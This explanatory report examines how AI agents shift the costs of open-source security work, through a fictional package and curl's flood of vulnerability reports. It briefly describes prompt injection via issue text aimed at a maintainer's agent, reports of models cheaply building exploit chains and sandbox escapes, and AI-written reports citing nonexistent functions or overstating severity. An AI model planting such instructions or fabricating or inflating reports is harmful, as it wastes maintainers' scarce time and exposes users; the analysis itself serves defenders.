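# How AI agents change the security economics of open-source maintenance

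## What does it take to maintain an open-source package?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and reuse. Developers seldom write a whole program themselves. For common jobs, such as reading a file format or encrypting a connection, they use packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. Programs download packages automatically from public services called package registries, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The packages a program needs to run are its dependencies. Packages have dependencies too, so a developer who installs one may receive dozens.

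A package's maintainers are the people with the authority to accept changes to it and publish its releases. Some do this as part of their jobs, and many are volunteers. Its downstream users are everyone whose software includes the package, directly or through other packages. A flaw in the package can become a flaw in all of that software, and anyone who manages to publish a new version, maintainer or not, can get code onto downstream users' machines.

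People on every side of this work now use AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It can read a project's code, run it, or write to the maintainers. An imaginary Python package, looseday, illustrates where agents make a difference. It turns dates as people type them ("3 March", "next Tuesday") into a form that a program can sort. Two volunteers, Ruth and Joakim, maintain it in the evenings. They keep the code in a repository, an online store of the files and their history, on the hosting platform GitHub. An ordinary month might go as follows.

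### An issue and a proposed change

On the 2nd, a user opens an issue (a public message on the repository's page) reporting that looseday crashes on "31 April". Ruth triages the report, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. She reproduces the crash and labels it a bug, which takes, say, forty minutes. The main danger at this stage is that she misjudges the report. If a visitor to somebody's website could trigger the crash on purpose, it is a security hole, and the issue has already made it public.

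Agents can do much of this work. The user's agent can write the issue, with steps to reproduce the crash. For maintainers, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of Agentic Workflows in June. Ruth writes instructions in ordinary English, and an agent sorts incoming issues, looks into failed tests and updates the documentation. An attacker can also open an issue and include a sentence meant for Ruth's agent. This is prompt injection, which means putting text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

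A week later, a stranger sends a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that adds Finnish month names. GitHub starts a continuous integration (CI) workflow, a script that runs automatically when code, an issue or a comment arrives. The workflow runs looseday's tests and they pass, but Joakim still has to work out whether the project should support Finnish month names, how the change affects odd inputs, and who will maintain it in two years. Say this takes him five hours over two evenings.

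Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience in 31 countries about pull requests that AI had largely written. The respondents did not treat AI authorship as a reason for rejection in itself. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale that fits the project, checks beyond the automatic tests and a person who will answer for the code afterwards. When a contributor leaves these out, the reviewer has to supply them. (These are people's accounts of their own habits, which may look different at eleven at night with forty pull requests open.)

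The stranger's agent can write the code, the tests, the description and the replies to Joakim's questions, as Robles and German point out in *You can contribute if you* (2026). Joakim's agent can summarise the change and try it on strange dates. An attacker can use an agent to prepare a helpful-looking change with a flaw inside, though people have done this without one. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user, lists a case at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which a contractor with repository access added code that redirected money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught it, but looseday has only two maintainers and so at most one second reviewer.

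### A private vulnerability report

On the 12th somebody finds that a date a few hundred characters long makes looseday hang, so a stranger could freeze any website that passes visitors' input to it. A flaw that an attacker can exploit to read data, alter data or make a system unavailable is called a vulnerability. The finder reports it through GitHub's private reporting form, and Ruth sees the report four days late. Maintainers are not notified of such reports by default, according to GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*.

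The usual next step is coordinated disclosure. The reporter and the maintainers keep the flaw secret, or under embargo, while they prepare a fix, then publish both the flaw and the fix. In its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, advises maintainers to acknowledge a report within one or two days. It adds that in a project with one to five maintainers, the maintainers themselves may be the security team.

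Organisations disagree about how long a security flaw should stay secret. A mailing list that Linux distributors share allows 14 days at most. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes after 45 days even if no fix exists, with a few exceptions, and Google's policy sets a 90-day deadline. A longer delay gives maintainers more time to get the fix right, but it also gives attackers more time to find the same flaw while users don't know about it.

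The finding is only a candidate report until Ruth has checked it. She may conclude that looseday works as intended, that this is an ordinary bug, that the reporter wants a new feature, or that the flaw is a security problem, in which case it becomes an accepted vulnerability. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) gives a rough estimate of one to eight hours per report, from people who work with maintainers. This example assumes Ruth needs four. A false report can easily take as long as a true one, because she never finds a working attack that would settle the question. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of projects' AI rules, likewise finds maintainers complaining that fabricated reports use up scarce security time.

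At this step, an agent can search the code for flaws, write a proof of concept (a small program that triggers the flaw) and draft a patch. This helps an attacker, who keeps the results, as much as a reporter, who sends them to Ruth. Aniszczyk and colleagues urge reporters to include the proof of concept and the patch, since these can save a maintainer hours. They also describe a new nuisance, in which a dozen people run the same tools on the same code and report the same flaw at about the same time. Agents also tend to overstate severity because they lack information about how the software is deployed. If Ruth has her own agent, it can help her reproduce the hang and match duplicates.

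### The fix, the release and the users

Joakim writes the fix in a private copy of the repository, because a public pull request would show attackers where to look. The usual CI workflow may not run on private copies. *Handling Vulnerability Reports* (2026), a Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) guide for small projects, therefore tells maintainers to run the tests on their own machines as best they can. Secrecy also limits how many people can check the work, and a fix that only two people have seen may miss a variant of the attack or break something else. Suppose the work takes six hours of a weekend. An agent can write the first draft, but Joakim still has to make sure the hang is gone.

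He also requests a CVE, a serial number in a worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It takes one to three days to arrive. Security scanners check the packages a program uses against this catalogue and alert downstream users who have never heard of looseday. The CVE, the public notice and the release take the two maintainers another two hours.

To publish, Joakim needs a release credential: a token, session or workflow identity that allows new versions to go out. The older kind is a long-lived token, in effect a password. A thief can use it until the owner notices and revokes it, as PyPI explains in its documentation. Trusted publishing does away with the stored password:

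1. The maintainers tell PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish looseday.
2. At release time, GitHub issues the running workflow a short-lived identity token that names both.
3. PyPI checks that token and returns an upload token, which expires after 15 minutes.

npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), it also attaches provenance automatically, a signed record of which repository and workflow built a package. Provenance would have helped in the case of Codecov, a code-testing service: an attacker with leaked credentials uploaded a malicious file, and SLSA notes that a provenance record would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. Neither measure does much against an attacker whose code already runs inside the workflow. npm maintainers can add a human check,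 which GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends: a new version waits until a malware scan has finished and a maintainer approves it.

The new looseday is now on the registry. Some downstream users' systems install the newest compatible version at their next build, without anyone checking it. Others stay on a fixed version until a person or a script changes it, which can take a long time. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 vulnerabilities in Maven, a package system for Java. They could date 1,677 cases in which a downstream project adopted a fix. In 85.3 per cent of these, the project adopted the fix only after the flaw had appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database, and the median delay in that group was 88 days. The dated cases cover under 4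 per cent of the exposed projects and leave out those that never updated, so exposed projects as a whole probably fare worse.

Those weeks help attackers. OpenSSF warns that they can usually work out the attack by comparing the old code with the new, so withholding the details delays them by a few days at most. An agent can also make that comparison and write the exploit.

### Agents and scripts

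Much of the automation in this story involves no AI. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to dependencies, follows fixed rules: if a newer version exists, open a pull request. It can still matter a great deal. Hasan and colleagues found a median of 10.4 days from release to adoption where a project had configured Dependabot's routine version updates, against 110.6 days where they found no sign of Dependabot. (Teams that configure it may be more diligent anyway, so the tool need not explain the whole gap.)

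An agent, by contrast, interprets instructions and decides what to do next. GitHub recommends ordinary scripts for builds, tests and deployments, where the same input should always give the same result, and agents for work such as triage and draft changes. Agents can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but each run costs money, up to $10 under GitHub's default limit, and a human has to review the output. By default, GitHub's agents can only read the repository, and a separate job carries out the few kinds of write operations that the maintainer has allowed.

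The distinction between agents and ordinary scripts matters just as much for attacks. The Codecov and SushiSwap incidents both date from 2021, before coding agents were in general use. Once an attacker has a release credential, a few lines of script are enough to upload a poisoned version, and a few more can search each infected machine for other credentials. A wave of malicious packages in 2026 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI made the attacks cheaper. To judge that, one needs to know which steps an agent performed and whether a script could have performed them instead.

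### Effort as a filter

Before agents, the person who reported the hang would have had to install looseday, read its code, find an input that broke it and write up the result. Suppose that took six hours. Most people who only wanted a CVE for their CV wouldn't have bothered, and those who did the work would often have noticed if the flaw wasn't real. So when Ruth received a detailed report, its arrival alone was some evidence that the flaw was real.

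Robles and German describe this effort as a costly signal. It suggested that a contribution was worth reading, and that a newcomer might be worth teaching even if their first patch was poor. AI weakens both signals, because a polished patch no longer shows that anyone spent time on it. Their account draws on the written AI policies of 209 projects and explains them well, but it does not measure how many frivolous reports the effort used to keep away.

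The filter was also crude. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programmes, writes in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that it screened for engagement without guaranteeing quality, and that it shut people out. Someone who knows Finnish dates well and Python badly can now send Joakim a decent patch. But maintainers also receive what they call slop, plausible-looking AI-generated reports or code of little or no value. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) argues that the effort of producing something plausible used to limit the burden of review, and that the supply of maintainers' labour has not grown to match the larger burden.

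Better AI does not bring the filter back. Aniszczyk and colleagues saw the quality of reports improve markedly a few months into 2026, but a correct report still takes Ruth hours, and she cannot tell from how polished a report looks whether it is worth that time.

### Who gains from the work

Ruth and Joakim have spent nearly eighteen maintainer-hours (hours of a maintainer's attention) this month, twelve of them on the vulnerability. The maintainers gain whatever safety the fix brings to their own programs, perhaps some reputation, and the satisfaction of having done it properly, but nearly all the rest of the benefit goes to strangers. In the Maven data of Hasan and colleagues, the median vulnerability reached 9 downstream projects and the most widespread reached 4,386. Fixing either one might take twelve hours.

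Economists call this an externality, an effect of someone's decision on people who have no part in it. If Ruth had ignored the report, most of the damage would have fallen on the websites that froze. When the benefits of a job go mostly to others, people tend to do less of it than everyone together would want, unless they are paid or unusually conscientious. Open source has relied heavily on conscientious people. Volunteers owe downstream users no support, and Aniszczyk and colleagues regard it as perfectly legitimate for a project to refuse AI-generated code or security analysis altogether.

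A second externality runs from the sender to the maintainer. As GitHub's Wolf puts it, the contributor may get the credit or the CVE, while the maintainer gets the upkeep. A person can send ten unchecked reports in a few minutes and use up a week of Ruth's evenings. Agents make that easier. They could also cut the hours Ruth needs to answer, but if she buys a subscription to sort her security reports, she is paying out of her own pocket to protect other people's websites.

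## How can the costs of attack and defence be compared?

The twelve hours Ruth and Joakim spent on one vulnerability mean little by themselves. They used the time well if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, but less well if ten other reports went unread in the meantime. A comparison needs the defenders' cost for each flaw they fix and the attackers' cost for each successful attack, and it also matters a good deal who pays those costs.

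### What one accepted vulnerability costs

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set out a simple cost model for hunting bugs with AI. (Mythos is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws.) They split a bug-hunting campaign into five costs:

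- Generation (G): running the model and its tools to produce candidate reports.
- Validation (V): reproducing the candidates and removing duplicates.
- Impact (I): proving that an attacker could do something with the flaw.
- Remediation (R): preparing tests, a patch and an explanation for reviewers.
- Triage (T): prioritising, disclosing, reviewing and shipping the fix.

Their "triage" starts only after someone has confirmed that the flaw is real. They call that earlier step "validation", and it is what Ruth was doing when she reproduced the hang in looseday.

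If the campaign yields N candidate reports and a share s of them are genuine vulnerabilities, then

cost per accepted vulnerability = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × s)

The formula leaves out I because a maintainer can often fix a flaw without proving that anyone could exploit it, whereas an attacker has to build the exploit. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox engineers generally rate a bug by the symptoms of the crash, assume that someone could exploit it with enough effort, and use the time they save to fix more bugs. For a flaw with proven impact, the formula becomes (G + V + I) ÷ (N × s × e), where e is the share of genuine vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

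Generation costs are easy to understate if only the successful run is counted. Pesoli and colleagues cite an example from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The run that found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole campaign of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average, excluding any review by outside maintainers.

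### Who pays for the wrong reports

In the model, every candidate incurs a validation cost (V = N × hours per candidate × hourly wage), but only accepted candidates incur a triage cost (T = N × s × hours × wage). This makes sense if the finder removes false candidates before reporting. If the finder skips this step, the validation cost falls on the maintainer, who cannot control how many reports arrive.

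Looseday's maintainers spend much less time if the sender validates candidate flaws before reporting them. Ruth needed four hours to confirm that the flaw was real, and the fix and release took another eight. Suppose one candidate in five is real. If the sender validates all five and forwards only the real one, the maintainers spend eight hours plus a few minutes running the proof of concept. If the sender forwards all five without checking them, the maintainers spend 5 × 4 + 8 = 28 hours.

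A company can put a wage of $150 an hour into the formula. Volunteers are unpaid, so using their wage would set the cost of their work to zero, even though they still spend time on it. Pesoli and colleagues therefore propose measuring accepted fixes per maintainer-hour for open source instead.

### Two worked examples

In early 2026 Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to examine nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code. Over two weeks it produced 112 reports, of which 22 were accepted as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. That is about 5.1 reports per accepted vulnerability and 8 per high-severity one. Nobody has published how many hours it took to check the reports, so Pesoli and colleagues try a range of values.

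The other example comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The company had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a 1.8-million-line business application, which took seven hours. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, quotes the result in his 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

| | Firefox campaign | Contrast scan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports or findings | 112 (measured) | 3,560 (measured) |
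| Accepted vulnerabilities | 22 (measured) | not established |
| Model fees | undisclosed | $315 (measured) |
| Checking time for each | 0.5 to 2 hours (assumed) | 0.5 hours (assumed) |
| Hourly cost of the checker | $100 to $250 (assumed) | $72 (assumed) |
| Resulting cost of checking | $5,600 to $56,000 | about $128,000 |

The Firefox range works out to between $255 and $2,545 for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. The range is a sensitivity check and is weak evidence of what Mozilla spent. It shows only that checking the model's findings can cost as much as running the model.

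The 5.1 figure also makes the campaign look more wasteful than it was. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash. Four out of five reports, 90 in total, were not vulnerabilities, but most of them still led to fixes, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*. The reports also included small test cases that let engineers reproduce problems quickly.

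The $128,000 figure needs more caution. It assumes that an engineer reads all 3,560 findings, and Contrast Security concedes that many aren't worth reading. The company also sells a rival approach, which watches programs as they run. But the figure allows only half an hour per finding, which is probably too little for a security report to an open-source project. Stenberg says each issue takes hours to days, and better reports take longer.

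Contrast also tried a more careful method, with a separate agent for each class of flaw. It didn't finish that scan, but it estimated that scanning the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model API fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 including human checking of the results. If the estimate is roughly right, the sloppy scan and the careful one cost about the same in total. A company that scans its own code pays that total, so it can choose between them on quality. A stranger who scans the code without checking the results pays only the API fees, so the $315 scan is the obvious choice.

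The sloppy scan cost about nine cents per finding. If credit for an accepted vulnerability is worth $100 to the sender, and forwarding a report takes no effort, sending reports is profitable even if only one in 1,100 is right. At four hours per report, Ruth would have to spend about 4,500 hours for every real flaw.

### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

Ruth can't buy an extra evening, so adding up dollars can hide the real constraint. The maintainers keep up only if

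reports per week × hours per report ≤ maintainer-hours available per week

Say Ruth and Joakim have six hours a week for security. Each report takes four hours to check, and one in five needs eight more for the fix and release, which gives an average of 5.6 hours. One report a week leaves them 24 minutes to spare. (Even that is optimistic, because reports don't arrive evenly. Three in one week would keep them busy for nearly three.)

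At two reports a week, the maintainers need 11.2 hours a week but have only six, so the backlog grows by 5.2 hours every week. After fifteen weeks, a new report will wait about 90 days before anyone opens it. By then, a reporter who follows Google's deadline may already have published the flaw. After a year, the queue holds about 48 reports, or 45 weeks of work. It will keep growing as long as reports arrive at the same rate and the maintainers keep answering them properly.

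Before that happened, real maintainers would skim the reports, close the reporting form or give up the project. But about one in five of those 48 reports describes a real vulnerability, and Ruth can't tell which ones without reading them.

Mozilla handled a similar surge in reports by assigning more people to it. It shipped 20 to 30 Firefox security fixes in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, and says over 100 people contributed code to the effort. A package with two volunteers cannot add people on that scale, so it has to reduce the number of reports or the hours each report takes.

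### The attacker's choice

Attackers have costs too. In the simplest version, an attacker compares the expected profit of each available route:

expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost

The comparison should subtract the risk of getting caught from the attacker's gain. Suppose that control of a company's server is worth $50,000 to an attacker. A new exploit chain (several exploits in sequence, each getting past one layer of protection) costs $40,000 and works half the time, for an expected loss of $15,000. An exploit for an old, published flaw costs $2,000 and works one time in five, because some servers haven't installed the fix, for an expected profit of $8,000. If an agent halves the cost of the new chain, its expected profit becomes $5,000, so the attacker still uses the old flaw because it is more profitable.

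So a method of attack can become much cheaper without anyone adopting it. But once the company installs its updates, the attacker switches to the cheaper chain, whereas at the old cost they would have gone elsewhere.

Incident data fit this picture of substitution, although most of them predate agents that write good exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite the telecoms company Verizon, whose 2025 report traced 20 per cent of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities, 22 per cent to misused credentials and 16 per cent to phishing. The security company Mandiant, which investigates a different set of break-ins, put exploits at 33 per cent, well ahead of both. About 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 had confirmed attacks by the end of the year. To compromise a package registry or a developer's account, Pesoli and colleagues argue, it may be cheaper and more reliable to steal credentials,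 phish a maintainer or recruit an insider than to develop a new exploit. (They also warn that the most expensive attacks seldom show up in public data.)

Market prices show what buyers consider scarce. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. According to SecurityWeek, the highest offers usually go to exploit chains that work remotely and need no action from the victim. An older Trend Micro study of criminal forums found that buyers typically offered $2,000 for an exploit of a known flaw and over $10,000 for an exploit of a flaw the software's makers didn't know about. These prices are for working access, so a candidate report about looseday would fetch far less.

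The attacker's chance of success also depends on how many honest people are searching the same code. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model this as a race in which researchers look for severe flaws to earn a bounty, attackers look for the same flaws to exploit them, and only the first to find a flaw can benefit from it. When the bounty platform introduces a rule against spam, such as a compulsory proof of concept or a deposit, the burden falls on researchers, since attackers don't submit reports.

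In the paper's main example, the stricter rules shrink the pool from about 26 expert researchers to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the software vendor's bill for breaches and bounties rises by about 9 per cent and its profit falls by about 3 per cent, because attackers win more of the races. As processing gets more expensive, the rules save more on reports, and beyond a certain point these savings outweigh the losses. Where that point lies depends on parameters that nobody has measured. The trade-off seems real, though, and Ruth would face it too if she required a working exploit with every report.

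### Defence as a shared effort

Many people could make looseday safer, and most of them will leave it to someone else. The economist Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses this with a small model. Each person chooses how much effort to put in, pays for that effort, and gets some benefit if the system works. The result depends on how the efforts combine:

- Total effort: reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.
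- Weakest link: it depends on the smallest effort.
- Best shot: it depends on the largest.

Looking for unknown flaws in looseday is roughly a total-effort problem, since each hour of testing adds to the others. Varian shows that the person with the highest benefit relative to cost then does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. Suppose x hours of work keep looseday safe with probability 1 − e^(−x/10). Ruth would lose $2,000 in a breach and values her time at $50 an hour, so alone she would work 14 hours. A company that would lose $20,000 and pays its engineer $100 an hour would work 30. If each acts in their own interest, the company works 30 hours and Ruth none. This is too little work, and the wrong person does it. The two together would do best if Ruth, whose time costs less, worked 38 hours and the company none, presumably with the company paying her.

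In practice, Ruth often does the work and the company benefits without contributing, perhaps because she cares about the package for its own sake, or because nobody at the company has heard of looseday.

Release credentials are a weakest-link problem. Two people can publish looseday, and an attacker needs only the more careless one's token. An agent that finds bugs does not protect against a stolen token. Security depends on the publisher with the least to gain from being careful, relative to the effort required. It tends to get worse as more people can publish, because a larger group is more likely to include someone careless. A program with sixty dependencies has much the same problem if a flaw in any of them exposes the whole program.

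Fixing a particular known flaw is closer to best shot. One good report with a working patch is enough for everybody, and eleven more reports of the same flaw add only reading time. Cheap bug-finding should help most here, because whoever is best placed to do the job can now do it for less. (Installing the fix is another matter. Each downstream user has to do that for themselves.)

Varian also adds an attacker, whose effort cancels out the defender's. The outcome depends on each side's cost relative to its stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make as much effort as possible. This puts volunteers at a disadvantage, because Ruth's stake is only the small loss she would suffer herself, while the attacker may stand to gain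 from everyone who uses looseday.

### Does cheaper bug-finding favour attackers?

Finding a flaw is only part of the work for either side, so a comparison also has to count the time spent fixing or exploiting it. Suppose a flaw takes 6 hours to find, 12 to check it and release a fix, and 60 to turn it into a reliable attack. If AI cuts the search time to zero and changes nothing else, the defenders' total falls by a third, from 18 hours to 12, and the attacker's falls by 9 per cent, from 66 to 60. On these invented numbers, defenders gain more. If AI also cuts the 60 hours to 6, the attacker finishes in half the time the defenders need. These totals are for a single flaw, which is all an attacker needs, while defenders have to fix every flaw and answer a queue of reports.

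So a good deal depends on how hard it still is to get from a bug to an attack. Pesoli and colleagues insist on keeping three things apart:

- A bug is a defect, which may crash the program and do nothing else.
- A crude exploit turns the bug into control over the program under easy conditions, for instance with protections switched off.
- A working exploit chain gets through the protections of a real target, reliably enough to use.

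In its Firefox campaign, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit the bugs it had found. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, in a test version of the browser without its sandbox. The sandbox confines the code that handles web pages, so that a flaw there doesn't give an attacker control of the whole computer. Finding a bug cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. Anthropic concluded in March 2026 that defenders had the advantage, but doubted it would last very long.

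AI models became much better at writing exploits within weeks. VentureBeat reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox 147, compared with two from Opus 4.6, and that in another case it chained four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

In June, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested flaws that vendors had already patched. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 Windows kernel flaws for about $2,200, or some $120 each, according to The Decoder. It also built eight complete chains from a restricted account to full control of the machine for about $15,700, or some $2,000 each. Exploiting a flaw still cost over ten times as much as triggering it, but most would-be attackers could afford $2,000. In March, the same sum paid for a crude exploit.

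Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest exploit chain took 5.7 hours. Hasan and colleagues found in their Maven data that downstream projects typically took weeks or months to adopt a fix. An attacker who starts from the patch can therefore be ready long before most users have updated, although Anthropic notes that a real campaign takes further work.

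Attackers don't strictly need access to the best models either. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) organised several agents around GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run without a provider's permission. On a benchmark of known flaws, each attempt cost $4.80, and the system produced about 19 successful exploits per $1,000. These figures exclude the cost of finding the flaws and reaching a real victim, because the agents started with a working trigger for each flaw and ran in a controlled environment.

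Turning a bug into an exploit is still hard where protections are strong or information is scarce. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that shows agents only the compiled program, the rate at which agents recovered the flaw was 64 to 79 percentage points higher than the rate at which they exploited it. *ExploitBench* (2026) tested models against Chrome's JavaScript engine with every protection switched on. An unreleased model could run code of its choice in 18 of 41 cases, while publicly available models mostly stalled much earlier.

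This offers little reassurance for small packages such as looseday, which has none of the layers of defence that Firefox has behind each bug. An attacker can freeze a website that uses looseday by sending it a date a few hundred characters long. The same line of text demonstrates the bug and serves as both the crude exploit and the working attack, so anyone who finds the bug already has a working attack.

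Attackers can also check their work more easily than maintainers can. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that building an exploit is hard, but testing one usually takes little effort and gives a clear result. An agent can try a thousand ideas against a copy of the target and keep whatever works. Ruth can test a report that way only if it includes a proof of concept.

Defenders also have advantages. Pesoli and colleagues point out that maintainers have the full build system, the tests and the authority to ship a fix, and that one pass over the code can find many problems worth fixing, whether or not they are exploitable. Fixing a flaw denies it to every future attacker, at least where users update. Mozilla's results support this. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them rated high-severity, in code that people had been testing for two decades.

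Maintainers can also block a whole class of attack, so they don't have to deal with each instance separately. After outside researchers repeatedly escaped the sandbox by tampering with the built-in objects that other JavaScript code relies on, Mozilla's engineers froze those objects by default. When they later read the logs of their AI bug hunt, they found that the model had repeatedly tried the same route and failed.

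## What happens when vulnerability reports become cheap to write?

The fullest public record of this change comes from curl, a data-transfer tool led by Daniel Stenberg, who writes about its security reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, and in weekly emails. He estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and fridges. Since 2025 the project has received a flood of bad reports and then a flood of good ones, which its maintainers have found harder to handle.

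### From slop to good reports

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, or about $1,100 each. Stenberg had thought the programme a success, but in *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) he considered ending the payments. About a fifth of that year's reports were slop, and only about 5 per cent described real vulnerabilities, down from roughly 15 per cent in 2024. In one false report, which Stenberg later analysed in a talk, the function at fault did not exist and the crash had never happened.

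The curl security team was receiving only two reports a week, but each one occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 maintainer-hours in total. With one real flaw in twenty reports, the team spent 30 to 240 maintainer-hours checking reports for each vulnerability. Some members may have only three hours a week for curl.

Curl's maintainers stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes their explanation that the rewards tempted people to make up problems and that the resulting reports overloaded the team. They also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many projects, to GitHub. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026), that move turned out to be a mistake, and they returned to HackerOne on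 1 March without restoring the rewards.

Reports became less frequent at first, as Stenberg noted in his weekly email of 12 February 2026, though some were still slop. Then the number rose again, and the reports were much better. By late April, according to a post in daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives*, 15 to 16 per cent of reports were confirmed, and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of the reports showed signs of AI.

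It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed, because curl changed the reward and the platform at the same time, while AI tools were improving. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. The poll was unscientific, but it suggests that better tools caused much of the change.

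| When | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 a week | roughly 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | "a small fraction" |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |
| Late May 2026 | more than 7 a week | 12 awaiting the next release |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Around 20 October 2026 | about 10 a day | 13 awaiting the next release |

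Some days are much worse than the averages suggest. On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth two years earlier in his weekly email of 18 May 2026. In October he spent a free Saturday catching up on the backlog, but about ten new reports a day arrived that weekend and in the days after, according to his email of 24 October 2026.

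Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the same number that its bug bounty produced in six years. Curl no longer has to pay people to look for flaws, but it now lacks enough people to deal with the flaws they find.

### Why a good report can take longer

If a report blames a function that doesn't exist, a maintainer can search for the name and close the report. A maintainer has to understand a good report before rejecting it, and a correct one requires further work. Daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes how Stenberg checks the claim, judges how much it matters, writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code, writes a detailed public advisory and keeps the reporter and the rest of the team informed. Writing the patch is usually quick, but assessing the report takes much longer and usually involves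 several people, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

Looseday's maintainers would see the same effect. Suppose twenty reports arrive, each takes Ruth four hours to check, and each real flaw takes another eight to fix and release. If one report is right, the batch takes 88 hours. If three are right, it takes 104. The second batch takes about 35 hours per fixed flaw instead of 88, but Ruth still has to find another 16 hours. If she could throw out the worst slop in ten minutes, the gap between the two batches' total hours would be wider.

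AI also makes reports long. One that arrived over Christmas ran to 736 lines, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 December 2025. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg complains that every report is now hundreds of lines long and often repeats itself. He prefers reports in which a person explains the problem in a short opening paragraph and attaches the rest. Curl's disclosure policy now asks people to write briefly, in their own voice, and not to paste in long AI explanations.

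Good reports are also harder to ignore with a clear conscience. People often tell Stenberg to ignore AI reports, and he answers that this would leave users exposed to real flaws. He was already working about 50 hours a week, and in May he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He considers the pressure primarily mental, since the maintainers could ignore all the reports if they wanted to.

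### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Stenberg finds that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling which bugs are also vulnerabilities. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he describes a common type of report in which a model combines curl's options in a sequence that makes something unexpected happen. Either nobody is likely to use that sequence, or the fault occurs every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice it at once.

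Curl got an unusually clean sample of such findings in November 2026, after it enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects on its own machines. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, relates that a single automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged that:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were "just bugs";
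- 3 were not even bugs;
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to a real defect and 11 per cent were vulnerabilities. About 43 per cent of ordinary reports earlier in the year were "just bugs".

Whether curl labels a flaw a bug or a vulnerability determines how much work other people have to do. A bug goes on the public list, and somebody fixes it when they have time. A vulnerability gets a CVE and an advisory, security scanners raise alerts, and companies have to find out whether the flaw affects them. All that effort is wasted if the flaw is a harmless bug, but users see no reason to update quickly if curl labels a real vulnerability as a bug.

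Curl's maintainers can't refuse to handle minor vulnerabilities either. The CVE programme has an appeals process, so if they withhold a CVE number from a real flaw, someone else can issue one. They have instead become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability and now dismiss more of the far-fetched cases.

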